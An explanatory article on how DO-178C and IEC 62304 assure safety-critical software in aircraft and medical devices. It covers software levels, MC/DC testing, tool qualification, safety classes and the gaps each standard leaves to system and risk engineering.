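# DO-178C, IEC 62304 and safety cases: what they require of safety-critical software and where they fall short

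## How software is judged safe in aircraft and medical devices

Safety-critical software is software that can injure or kill people if it behaves incorrectly, such as the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces or meters a drug through an infusion pump. DO-178C, from the aviation standards body RTCA, is guidance for developing the software in civil aircraft. IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the development of software in medical devices. Both set out work for the developer to do and records to keep, and regulators accept that work as grounds for trusting the software. Neither includes a test that the finished program can pass or fail.

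RTCA published DO-178 in 1982 and revised it as DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in 1992 and DO-178C in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes B as a complete rewrite and C as only an update. The IEC published IEC 62304 in 2006 and amended it in 2015. A second edition is still in draft, and the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, reported in July 2026 that it may not appear until 2029.

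### Random failures and systematic faults

A hydraulic pump fails because it wears, corrodes or overheats. Engineers can run many pumps, count the failures per hour, and calculate the probability that two independent pumps fail on the same flight. Software does not wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake, called a systematic fault, in the requirements, design or code, and it fails every time the conditions that trigger the fault recur.

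Suppose a routine divides by ground speed without checking for zero. The fault is present in every aircraft from the first day, but it may stay hidden for years until the routine runs on an aircraft that is standing still. A second computer running the same program doesn't help, because it makes the same error at the same moment. One can still define a failure rate for software as how often real operation produces the conditions that trigger a fault, but that rate depends on faults that nobody has found yet.

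In *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an advisory circular on analysing aircraft failures, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote that the circular's methods did not directly apply to software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. The agency referred manufacturers to DO-178A instead. Under the circular's replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an error in requirements or design may cause a failure but does not count as one.

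Developers also cannot test every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts what it calls development assurance, which is planned and systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous the work has to be.

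IEC 62304 handles the missing failure rate by requiring manufacturers to assume, when classifying their software, that the probability of a software failure is 1. The Johner Institute complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the accompanying explanation that this assumption serves only to set the software's safety class.

### Process, product and argument

An assessor can decide whether a program is acceptable in broadly three ways: by judging the process that produced it, by testing the program itself, or by asking for an argument from evidence to an explicit claim of safety.

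Judging the process means checking whether the developers wrote requirements down, reviewed them, traced each one to code and tests, and controlled changes. This approach is attractive because an assessor can check these things, but the evidence is indirect, since a team can hold every review and still miss a fault. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that no objective in DO-178C directly measures what the software contributes to system safety, or even whether it is correct.

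Testing the product gives direct evidence about the cases tried. If testers pick cases at random to match the pattern of real use, they can also estimate how often the program fails. The nuclear industry does this for protection systems, which shut a reactor down in an emergency. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), the industry assumes that the software has faults and typically runs enough random tests to support a failure probability below one in a thousand each time the system is needed. Aircraft software faces a far stricter target, and it is doubtful that testing can show it is met.

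The argument approach produces a safety case. Holloway and Graydon use a common definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They omit the usual adjectives "compelling, comprehensible and valid" because a bad safety case is still a safety case. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any property, such as security.

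DO-178C and IEC 62304 mainly set requirements for the development process, including a good deal of testing, and neither requires a safety case. Rushby thinks the difference between a standard and a safety case is smaller than it looks. On his account, a standards committee in effect debates a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, decides what evidence it would need, and publishes the list of evidence without the argument. The list draws on a lot of experience and sets a minimum for every developer. But it may require too little evidence about the particular dangers of an unusual system, and this can go unnoticed because the developer only has to supply what is on the list. A safety case can fit one system closely, though it has less collective scrutiny behind it.

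### Where DO-178C begins

Before DO-178C is applied, other engineers should have worked out what could hurt people. US regulation 25.1309 applies to transport-category airplanes, the class that includes airliners, and requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. Manufacturers show that they meet this requirement through a system safety assessment, which *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) defines as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. Analysts ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked incorrectly, and put every resulting failure condition into one of five severity categories.

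| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
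| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Two documents from the engineering society SAE International guide the work. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers the methods of safety assessment. Engineers work downwards from the whole aircraft, adding backups and monitors where a failure would be too dangerous, until they reach components whose insides they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for those components and demand a correct implementation. Where the component is software, DO-178C governs the implementation. The safety assessment also assigns the software a level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect. The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives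 apply.

DO-178C is voluntary in principle. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of showing compliance with the regulations and allows others.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The target for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. As the FAA tells the history, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share:

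10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby gives a second derivation, based on fleet size. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one catastrophic condition has about a one in a hundred chance of occurring in the fleet's lifetime. But recent aircraft types are produced in the thousands. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 5,000 would fly about 5 × 10⁸ hours, and a condition that only just met the target would have roughly a 40% chance of occurring. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type.

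The FAA keeps the figure, arguing that safety in service has been acceptable, but does not treat meeting it as sufficient. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and the agency will not accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the failure can happen. It applies the numbers only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, which, by its 1988 reasoning, exclude software mistakes.

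So there is a gap. Regulators set the requirement for the aircraft as a rate of failure, while DO-178C produces evidence of correctness, and more of it at Level A than at Level D. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? Rushby, who finds that the question has received scant attention, answers it with the idea of possible perfection. Perfect software, in this sense, would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be sure that a given program is perfect, but one can attach a probability to it, and then, for a single demand on the software:

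P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

More verification makes it more likely that no dangerous fault remains, which lowers P(imperfect), the first term on the right. The nuclear industry sets this term at 1 and tests to keep the second term small. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second term at 1 and relies entirely on keeping P(imperfect) low. This makes sense of the software levels, but the approach requires a value for P(imperfect), and meeting DO-178C's objectives does not provide one.

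### What surrounds IEC 62304

Medical device regulation has no counterpart to the 10⁻⁹ figure. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They identify hazards, such as an unlimited flow of a drug, estimate how severe and how probable the harm would be, and add risk control measures, such as a hardware limiter on the pump. ISO 13485 covers quality management, the company's general procedures for designing, making and correcting its products. The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has incorporated ISO 13485 into its own quality rules, effective 2 February 2026.

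IEC 62304 requires a quality management system, for which most companies use ISO 13485. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* also calls ISO 14971, the risk management standard, a prerequisite for IEC 62304 to work as intended. IEC 62304 sorts software into safety classes by the worst injury it could contribute to, and the class determines how much of the work is compulsory. Rushby suspects that a common standard suits aircraft better than medical devices, since passenger aircraft are all fundamentally alike and medical devices vary widely.

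DO-178C and IEC 62304 both concentrate on verification, which checks that software meets its requirements, rather than validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones. In aircraft, engineers validate the system requirements under ARP4754B, before DO-178C applies. The scope statement of IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (IEC, 2006), excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

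Rushby illustrates this with a fuel management program. Its requirements specify how to pump fuel between the tanks, while the safety analysis covers whether the aircraft stays balanced and the engines keep running. If the pumping rules are wrong, the program can follow them perfectly and still starve an engine. Both standards do link software development to safety analysis. DO-178C sends derived requirements, which developers add along the way, back for safety assessment, and IEC 62304 has a chapter on how software contributes to hazardous situations, but both still depend heavily on work done outside them.

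### Whether compliance works

The usual evidence in aviation that software standards such as DO-178C work is the safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error.

Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, do not think the record shows whether the standards work. Careful companies might build safe software with or without a standard. Nobody has measured how closely compliance correlates with safety, and many systems have been used too little to show how often very rare events occur. Assessors may differ in strictness, and a standard that worked well for older systems may work badly for more complex and connected ones. It is also unclear what it means for a standard to "work". It might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, stop certain known mistakes, keep out incompetent developers,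 or just give certifiers the leverage to insist on changes. Graydon and Holloway describe relying on a standard without knowing whether it works as an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects the data.

The existing evidence is of several kinds. Accident reports show how particular systems failed and whether the software did what its requirements specified. Service records, recalls and inspections of certified code give some idea of how many faults get through, although the first two include only faults that somebody noticed and reported. Researchers have run experiments on the verification methods that the standards rely on, and reliability theory shows the limits of what any amount of testing could establish. An analyst can also write out the argument that a standard leaves unstated, as Holloway and Graydon did for DO-178C, and look for unsupported steps.

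## What DO-178C requires

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are things an applicant has to show about the software and the work behind it. The applicant is the company seeking approval, usually the maker of the aircraft or of equipment for it. Level A software has 71 objectives and Level E software has none. DO-178C also suggests activities for meeting the objectives, but Holloway and Graydon point out that an applicant may choose others if the certification authority agrees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), like the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance among others. But EASA's guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017) says that an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

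The evidence consists of records called life-cycle data. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists 22 kinds. They include the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, where the applicant explains how it intends to comply, and the Software Accomplishment Summary, where it reports what it did. The applicant submits a few of the records to the authority and must produce any others on request.

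### One requirement, from system to object code

Suppose an airliner has a valve that sends hot air from the engines to the wings to keep ice off them. The system safety assessment has put the valve's control software at Level A, so every objective applies. The system engineers have written a requirement for the valve, and the software team has to turn it into a working program.

| Step | Example | Main objective | Check | Where the team records the item |
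|---|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Heat the wings when there is ice in flight, or when the crew selects heating | None in DO-178C | System engineers validate it | System documents |
| High-level requirement | Open the valve if the detector reports ice and the aircraft is airborne, or if the crew's switch is on. Otherwise close it | Complies with the system requirement | Review or analysis | Software Requirements Data |
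| Low-level requirement | Every 100 milliseconds, read the three signals and set `valve_open` to true or false by this rule | Complies with the high-level requirement | Review or analysis | Design Description |
| Source code | `valve_open := (ice and airborne) or switch_on;` | Complies with the low-level requirement | Review or analysis | Source Code |
| Executable object code | The machine instructions loaded into the valve computer | Complies with both levels of requirement, copes with abnormal inputs and works on the real computer | Mostly tests | Executable Object Code |

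The results of all these reviews, analyses and tests go into another record, the Software Verification Results. The tests themselves go into the Software Verification Cases and Procedures.

A further record, the Trace Data, links the steps in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links from a system requirement down to the code and the tests that exercised it, which shows that the team implemented the requirement. Following the links up from a line of code shows why it was written. Code that traces to no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something that nobody asked for or assessed.

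Some of the checks depend heavily on judgement. For instance, high-level requirements must be accurate, but Holloway and Graydon found no definition of "accurate" in DO-178C, so the applicant and the authority need to share one already. Reviewing source code also has limits. DO-178B listed the program's worst-case running time among the things to establish this way. According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), this was reasonable when programmers wrote instructions for the processor directly, but it is often impossible now. DO-178C keeps worst-case running time in the source code review and adds that some tests may also be necessary.

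### Requirements that the developers add

Ice detectors sometimes give a brief false signal. The software team might therefore require the detector to report ice for two seconds before the valve opens. The system requirement doesn't include a delay, so the two-second delay is a derived requirement.

The team has to record why the derived requirement exists and send it to the system engineers, including those who do the safety assessment. These engineers may accept two seconds and reject sixty, because they know how fast ice builds up and the programmers probably don't. The rule applies to derived low-level requirements as well as high-level ones, from Level C upwards.

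This feedback matters because almost everything else in DO-178C concerns correctness. Software that meets the system requirements is safe if those requirements cover everything needed for safety, but this no longer follows if the developers add behaviour that no safety engineer has seen. The feedback only works if the developers recognise what they have added. They could link the two-second delay to the original requirement, treat it as an implementation detail, and never report it. To prevent this, DO-178C defines a derived requirement by its content. A requirement that traces to a higher-level one is still derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level one specifies. Pothon warns that applying this definition correctly takes an experienced and mature team.

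### What each level adds

Level D has the fewest objectives, and each level up to Level A adds more. Some objectives require independence, which for verification means that someone other than an item's developer checks it.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Sound high-level requirements, tests against them, configuration control, quality assurance |
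| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Low-level requirements and source code, tests against the low-level requirements, statement coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Verifiable design and code, compatibility with the target computer, decision coverage |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | MC/DC, and a check on object code that does not trace to source code |

The totals come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. They match the differences between levels described by Holloway and Graydon and by Pothon. The counts of objectives that require independence are less certain. Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, while other published tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2. The lower figures are probably right. They follow if only the quality assurance objectives need independence at Levels C and D, since there are five of those at Level C and two at Level D. Level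 B then adds 13, which Holloway and Graydon list individually.

Moving from Level D to Level C adds more than half of all the objectives. At Level D, the applicant mostly treats the program as a black box. The high-level requirements have to be sound, and the object code has to pass tests written from them, including tests with abnormal inputs. The applicant doesn't have to submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence. At Level C, reviewers also have to compare the design with the requirements and the code with the design.

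DO-178B had required Level D applicants to develop a design and source code but hardly required anyone to verify them. DO-178C dropped both as certification evidence, mainly so that companies could use ready-made software whose vendors don't release the source code. But Pothon notes that Level D applicants must still archive whatever they would need to regenerate the software, which is difficult without the source code.

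Level B adds only seven objectives to Level C's, but it requires more of the checking to be independent, meaning done by someone other than the person who produced the work. The engineer who wrote the anti-ice requirement may also confirm that it complies with the system requirement at Level C, but not at Level B. Level B also requires independence in checking the low-level requirements, comparing the source code with them, and testing the object code against them. Level A adds two more objectives and requires independence for another twelve.

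Components at different levels can share a computer if partitioning keeps them apart, so that a fault in a Level D maintenance log, say, cannot overwrite the memory of a Level A flight control function. Verifying the partitioning is an objective even at Level D.

The rationale for each objective in DO-178C, such as why decision coverage begins at Level B and not at Level C, appears in a companion document, DO-248C, which also answers common questions about the guidance. The DO-178C committee meant to write this rationale early on, which would have helped settle its debates, but according to Pothon it finished the text too late for that.

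### Why tests come from requirements

DO-178C requires testers to write their tests from the requirements. They work out from the requirement what the valve should do when there is ice and the aircraft is airborne, set up those inputs, and compare the actual result with the expected one. A tester who worked from the code instead would tend to confirm whatever the code already does. If the programmer had forgotten the crew's switch, nothing in the code would prompt the tester to test it.

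The same rule covers robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs such as a missing or out-of-range detector signal. Some users of DO-178B treated these as extra tests not based on any requirement. DO-178C makes clear that a requirement must first state the correct response, because otherwise a tester cannot tell whether the program passed.

The applicant then carries out two kinds of coverage analysis. One checks that every requirement has adequate tests. The other, from Level C upwards, measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the requirements-based tests alone exercised. An engineer who finds an unexecuted line cannot simply write a test to execute it, because the measurement is meant to show why the requirements-based tests missed it.

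Suppose the measurement shows that no test has reached a branch that opens the valve whenever the outside air is colder than −40°C. If the testers overlooked a requirement for this branch, they need another test. If the programmer had a good reason for it that nobody wrote down, the team has to add the requirement and, if it is a derived one, send it for safety assessment. If the branch is left over from an earlier design, it is extraneous code and the team should remove it. Deactivated code, by contrast, has requirements but is not supposed to run on this aircraft, perhaps because it serves another model. The applicant has to show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

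Level C also requires an analysis of data coupling and control coupling, which are how components pass data to one another and trigger one another's execution. The analysis again checks whether the requirements-based tests exercised these connections. Two components can each pass their own tests and still use different units for a number that one sends to the other.

### MC/DC by example

In the valve code, `ice`, `airborne` and `switch_on` are conditions, each either true or false. The whole expression is a decision. With A for ice, B for airborne and C for the switch, the decision is:

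(A and B) or C

Statement coverage, the Level C criterion, requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. This line is a single statement, so one test is enough. Decision coverage, for Level B, requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Neither criterion requires much testing of the individual conditions. Two tests in the air with the switch off, one with ice and one without, would give full decision coverage without ever trying the aircraft on the ground or the switch on.

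Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for Level A, requires the tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests suffice:

| Test | A: ice | B: airborne | C: switch on | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Open |
| FTF | False | True | False | Closed |
| TFF | True | False | False | Closed |
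| TFT | True | False | True | Open |

In TTF and FTF, the aircraft is airborne and the switch is off. Only the ice signal differs, and the valve changes, so this pair isolates the ice detector. TTF and TFF isolate the airborne signal in the same way, and TFF and TFT isolate the switch. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can be enough.

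Exactly one condition changes in each of these pairs. That is impossible when a variable appears twice in a decision, since both appearances change together. DO-178C therefore also accepts masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as they could not have caused the difference in outcome. Under masking MC/DC, FTF and TFT would isolate the switch. The ice and airborne signals both change between these tests, but "A and B" is false each time, so only the switch can have opened the valve.

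Because MC/DC is measured on the code, it can miss a condition that the programmer left out. If the programmer forgot the airborne signal and wrote `ice or switch_on`, the tests TTF, FTF and FTT would all pass. They would also achieve full MC/DC, because the faulty code contains only two conditions and the tests isolate both. The safeguard is the other coverage analysis, which compares the tests with the requirements. The requirement mentions the airborne signal, so a reviewer should notice that no test puts the aircraft on the ground.

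No such safeguard exists if the requirement itself omits something. Suppose the hot-air duct can leak, and opening the valve during a leak would overheat the wing structure. The valve should stay closed during a leak, even if the ice detector signals ice. If neither the system requirement nor the software requirement mentions leaks, the code has no condition for them, the four tests pass, and MC/DC is complete. The reviews pass too, because every step agrees with the one above it. DO-178C states that records should be complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires an applicant to show that the requirements are complete.

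Experiments can measure how many more faults MC/DC catches than weaker criteria. Pothon says that people in the industry argue more about what MC/DC means and how to apply it than about how well it detects errors.

The other objective that applies only at Level A concerns the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Compilers sometimes insert instructions that have no counterpart in the source, such as a check that the program is not reading past the end of a list. Tests that cover all of the source may never exercise these instructions, so the applicant has to look for them and verify that they are correct. DO-178C extends the search to the linker and any other tool that helps generate the final object code.

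### Configuration control, quality assurance and data files

All this evidence is worthless if it describes a different version of the program from the one on the aircraft, so six configuration management objectives apply from Level D upwards. The team has to label each version of each item, set baselines to measure changes against, track problems and changes, archive everything, and control which program goes into which aircraft. It also has to control its tools, including the compiler. If an operator reports ten years later that the anti-ice valve sometimes stays shut, engineers will need to rebuild the exact program on that aircraft, and a newer compiler might produce slightly different instructions from the same source code.

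Quality assurance staff, whose job is separate from verification, check whether the team followed its own plans. At Level D they must obtain assurance that the work complied with the approved plans and that someone held a conformity review, a final check on whether the software and its records are complete and ready for release. Level C adds written standards for requirements, design and code, and quality assurance staff must confirm that the team followed those too and that each stage met the agreed conditions before the next one began. The applicant is responsible for its suppliers' work as well as its own, and its plans must explain how it will oversee those suppliers.

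Many avionics programs read settings from a separate file, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item file. The anti-ice program might serve two aircraft models whose valves take different times to open, with the times in a table. A wrong number in the table can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code. Retesting the whole program after every change to a number would be wasteful, so DO-178C allows the applicant to verify the file separately if the high-level requirements define its structure and the permitted range of values, and tests show that the program works throughout that range and handles a malformed file. Someone then has to verify that the actual values are correct, since a number can be within range and still be wrong for the aircraft.

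### When a tool does the checking

A team that skips manual work because a tool generates or checks its code has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool can be trusted for that use. A compiler normally needs no qualification, because the team tests the object code it produces.

DO-178C determines how much evidence a tool needs, on a scale from tool qualification level (TQL) 1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The answer depends on the software level and on what could go wrong:

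| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and the applicant also uses the result to justify skipping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could fail to detect an error, and the applicant relies on it for nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

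A generator that turns diagrams into valve code belongs in the top row, unless the team verifies the code as if a person had written it. A checker that confirms programmers followed the coding standard belongs in the bottom row. A tool that proves the code never divides by zero might belong in the middle row, if the applicant also used the proof to justify skipping some robustness tests. Pothon explains the stricter treatment by describing verification as a series of filters. An applicant that removes a filter because it trusts the tool needs better grounds for that trust.

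A separate document, DO-330, specifies the evidence required. For TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to show that the tool meets its users' needs in their own working environment. TQL-4 also requires a full description of the tool's functions and verification that the tool matches it. DO-178B had applied the objectives for airborne software to the tools in the top row, but those objectives suited the tools poorly. An engineer can restart a code generator that runs out of memory on an office computer, but the same failure in a flight control computer could be catastrophic.

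### Supplements and revisions

DO-178C does not depend on any particular programming technique. Three supplements add, change or remove some of its objectives for techniques that raise special problems. EASA expects applicants who use one of these techniques to apply the matching supplement together with DO-178C.

DO-331 covers models, such as a diagram of control logic from which engineers derive the code. It allows the applicant to meet some objectives by simulating the model instead of through reviews and analyses. The applicant must then show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. EASA also asks for a detailed justification for each objective met this way.

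DO-332 covers object-oriented programming. In an object-oriented language, an instruction such as "close" may run different routines depending on which kind of valve the program is handling at that moment, so a reviewer cannot always tell from the instruction which routine will run. DO-332 adds objectives to verify that every routine that might run is a valid substitute for the others, and that the program manages memory reliably when it creates objects during flight.

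DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A proof can cover all possible inputs, rather than the sample that tests cover, and DO-333 allows proof to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant still has to run tests on the real computer. Like MC/DC, proof can't detect a condition that is missing from the requirement. It could show that the valve code matches its requirement for all eight combinations even though the requirement omits the leaking duct.

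RTCA has not revised DO-178C since publishing it in 2011. In a June status report on RTCA's work, the FAA (2026) lists no new edition in preparation, but it does list another supplement, DO-395, on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. Such software is hard to approve above Level D because its developers often have no requirements or design records to provide. The title listed by the FAA (2025) also included service history, meaning evidence from past use, but the 2026 title does not. The FAA plans to follow the supplement with a new edition of its advisory circular, AC 20-115E. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes DO-178C as ED-12C, set a target date of 30 June 2026 for its version of the supplement and June 2027 for a revised one. In 2019, EASA and the FAA set up a joint task force to develop criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C.

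New software still doesn't always follow DO-178C. EASA lets companies keep their DO-178B processes for new projects if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and have not changed significantly. These companies cannot claim that their software satisfies DO-178C. The concession is little cause for alarm, since the committee set out to update DO-178B "without raising the bar", as Pothon puts it.

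### What DO-178C leaves to others

DO-178C describes how system requirements and software levels reach the software team, mostly for information. It has no objective to validate the system requirements or check that the level is right. Suppose a safety engineer overlooks a way the anti-ice valve could cause a crash and assigns the software Level D. The developers could meet all 26 Level D objectives without discovering the mistake, and 45 other objectives that might have exposed a dangerous fault would not apply.

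DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level. The figures Rapita Systems prints beside Level A (10⁻⁹) and Level B (10⁻⁷) are targets for failure conditions of aircraft systems. Where DO-178C allows an applicant to rely on service history, it does not specify how many hours are enough. An applicant who wants more credit needs more history and has to agree the amount with the authority.

Protection against single event upsets, in which an energetic particle flips a bit in a chip, also begins outside the software process. System engineers decide whether hardware or software should handle them, and the software team implements any protection assigned to software.

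DO-178C therefore relies on system engineers to get the requirements right, which they failed to do before some aircraft accidents. Holloway and Graydon add that DO-178C alone would work badly in an industry where software developers usually write their own requirements. They also doubt that even aviation can keep safety assessment and software development apart indefinitely, because software is taking over more of the aircraft's functions and becoming harder to separate from the rest of the system.

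## What IEC 62304 requires

IEC 62304 gives the software team a share of the safety analysis, most of which DO-178C leaves to system engineers. The standard describes five processes: development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. Each process consists of activities and tasks, and each requirement is labelled with the safety classes it applies to. Of the three classes, Class C is the strictest, whereas the strictest level in DO-178C is Level A.

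The manufacturer decides how to organise the work and what to call the documents. IEC's *Health software* (2019), a draft of the second edition, explains that the standard calls for adequate evidence of each task but does not prescribe its format. If a requirement includes the words "as appropriate", the manufacturer must meet it or document a reason for not doing so.

### The five processes

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate set by a nurse. Suppose a manufacturer is writing the program that controls the pump's motor.

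Development begins with a plan and software requirements, such as keeping the flow within 5% of the nurse's setting. In Classes B and C, the team then divides the program into parts, checks the smallest parts (software units) and tests them together. In every class, the team tests the complete program against its requirements. The test record must allow someone else to repeat the test, so it includes the expected results, the version tested, the equipment and tools, the date and the name of the person responsible. Finally, the team lists the known anomalies, archives the program and releases it to the engineers responsible for the whole pump, who still have to show that the pump is fit for use.

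For maintenance after release, the manufacturer writes a plan, collects feedback from users and decides whether each reported problem affects safety. The manufacturer repeats any development activities that a modification affects. According to the 2019 draft, maintenance is as important as development because inappropriate updates and upgrades have contributed to incidents in healthcare. The process produces a maintenance plan, evaluations of the feedback, and approved change requests.

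In the risk management process, the software team identifies which parts of the program could contribute to a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to a hazard. A drug pump, for example, might deliver too much because the code converts units wrongly or because the operating system delays a command to stop the motor. The team chooses a risk control measure for each cause and verifies that it works. It then documents the chain from the hazardous situation to the part of the program involved, the cause, the measure and the evidence that the measure works. DO-178C's software process has no equivalent chain.

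For configuration management, the manufacturer must keep a list of every part of the program and its version, with a history of approved changes. For problem resolution, it must keep a report on each problem, the results of the investigation and a record of the check that the fix worked. It must also look for trends across the reports. According to the Johner Institute, many manufacturers don't understand why maintenance and problem resolution both require problem reports, and are unsure which process a report belongs to.

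### How the safety class is set

IEC's 2015 amendment defines the classes by the risk that remains after protections outside the software:

- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Class B:** the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
- **Class C:** the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

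The outside protection may be hardware, an independent software system or a healthcare procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose. Protections inside the software do not count. The 2006 edition classified software by severity, and only a hardware measure could lower the class, one step at a time. Christian Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the amendment was partly meant to keep manufacturers' software from consistently ending up in Class C, but that whether it succeeded is debatable.

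The manufacturer must assume a software failure probability of 1 when it sets the class, so it cannot use its programmers' care to justify putting the pump program in Class A. If the pump delivers morphine and has no other protection, a software failure could cause a fatal overdose, so the rate-control software is in Class C.

Now suppose the manufacturer adds an independent circuit that cuts power to the motor above a fixed speed. The patient receives an overdose only if the circuit fails too. If the circuit fails to act once in 100,000 times, the calculation for classification is:

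1 × 0.00001 = 0.00001

If the manufacturer's risk criteria accept that figure for a fatal overdose, this hazard no longer keeps the software in Class C. But the manufacturer has to consider the other hazards as well:

| Pump | Remaining danger from a software failure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No limiter | Fatal overdose | C |
| Limiter prevents fatal overdoses but allows milder ones | Unacceptable risk of non-serious injury | B |
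| Limiter prevents every harmful overdose, and an interruption does no harm | Acceptable risk only | A |
| Same limiter, but the drug keeps the patient's blood pressure up | Death if the flow stops | C |

In the last case, the limiter does not stop the pump from delivering too little, so the manufacturer would need another protection, such as an independent alarm that alerts a nurse in time.

If the limiter is a second program on its own processor, it takes its class from the risk it controls. The strictest work then moves to the limiter, which may be much smaller and easier to verify than the main program. This is a good reason to allow reclassification, but it depends heavily on the limiter's independence. A limiter that reads the same faulty flow sensor as the main program would not help.

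The class also depends on the manufacturer's own definition of acceptable risk under ISO 14971, so two companies could give identical programs different classes. The Johner Institute finds another problem in the amendment's decision chart, where one question is whether failure of the software results in unacceptable risk. It calls the phrase "almost absurd" because manufacturers have to reduce risks to an acceptable level before they sell a device, so a literal reading would put all software in Class A. The chart makes sense only if manufacturers ignore the protections inside the software when they answer the question.

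### What each class must do

| Work | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Not required | Describe the main parts and their interfaces | As B, plus any segregation needed to control risk |
| Detailed design | Not required | Divide the software into units | As B, plus a written design for each unit and its interfaces |
| Unit verification | Not required | Set methods and acceptance criteria, then verify the units | As B, plus further criteria, such as fault handling and the initialisation of variables |
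| Integration testing | Not required | Required | Required |
| System testing | Required | Required | Required |
| Known anomalies at release | List them | List them and evaluate their risk | As B |

Before 2015, IEC 62304 required system testing only for Class B and C software. That year's amendment extended the requirement to Class A, along with the duties to list known anomalies and archive the software. The amendment also requires manufacturers of Class B and C software to identify the kinds of defect that their programming technology tends to introduce, and to document evidence that these defects do not cause unacceptable risk.

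The limiter therefore saves the pump manufacturer a lot of work, because the standard doesn't require an architecture, a detailed design or any testing below the level of the complete program for Class A software. If the analysis behind the limiter is wrong, a program that can kill has received the least scrutiny the standard allows.

Even in Class C, the standard lets the manufacturer decide how large a software unit is, and a note in the amendment accepts that some software systems are not divided at all. Unit verification can consist of code review instead of testing. A manufacturer with large units and a light review could therefore comply, although an auditor might object.

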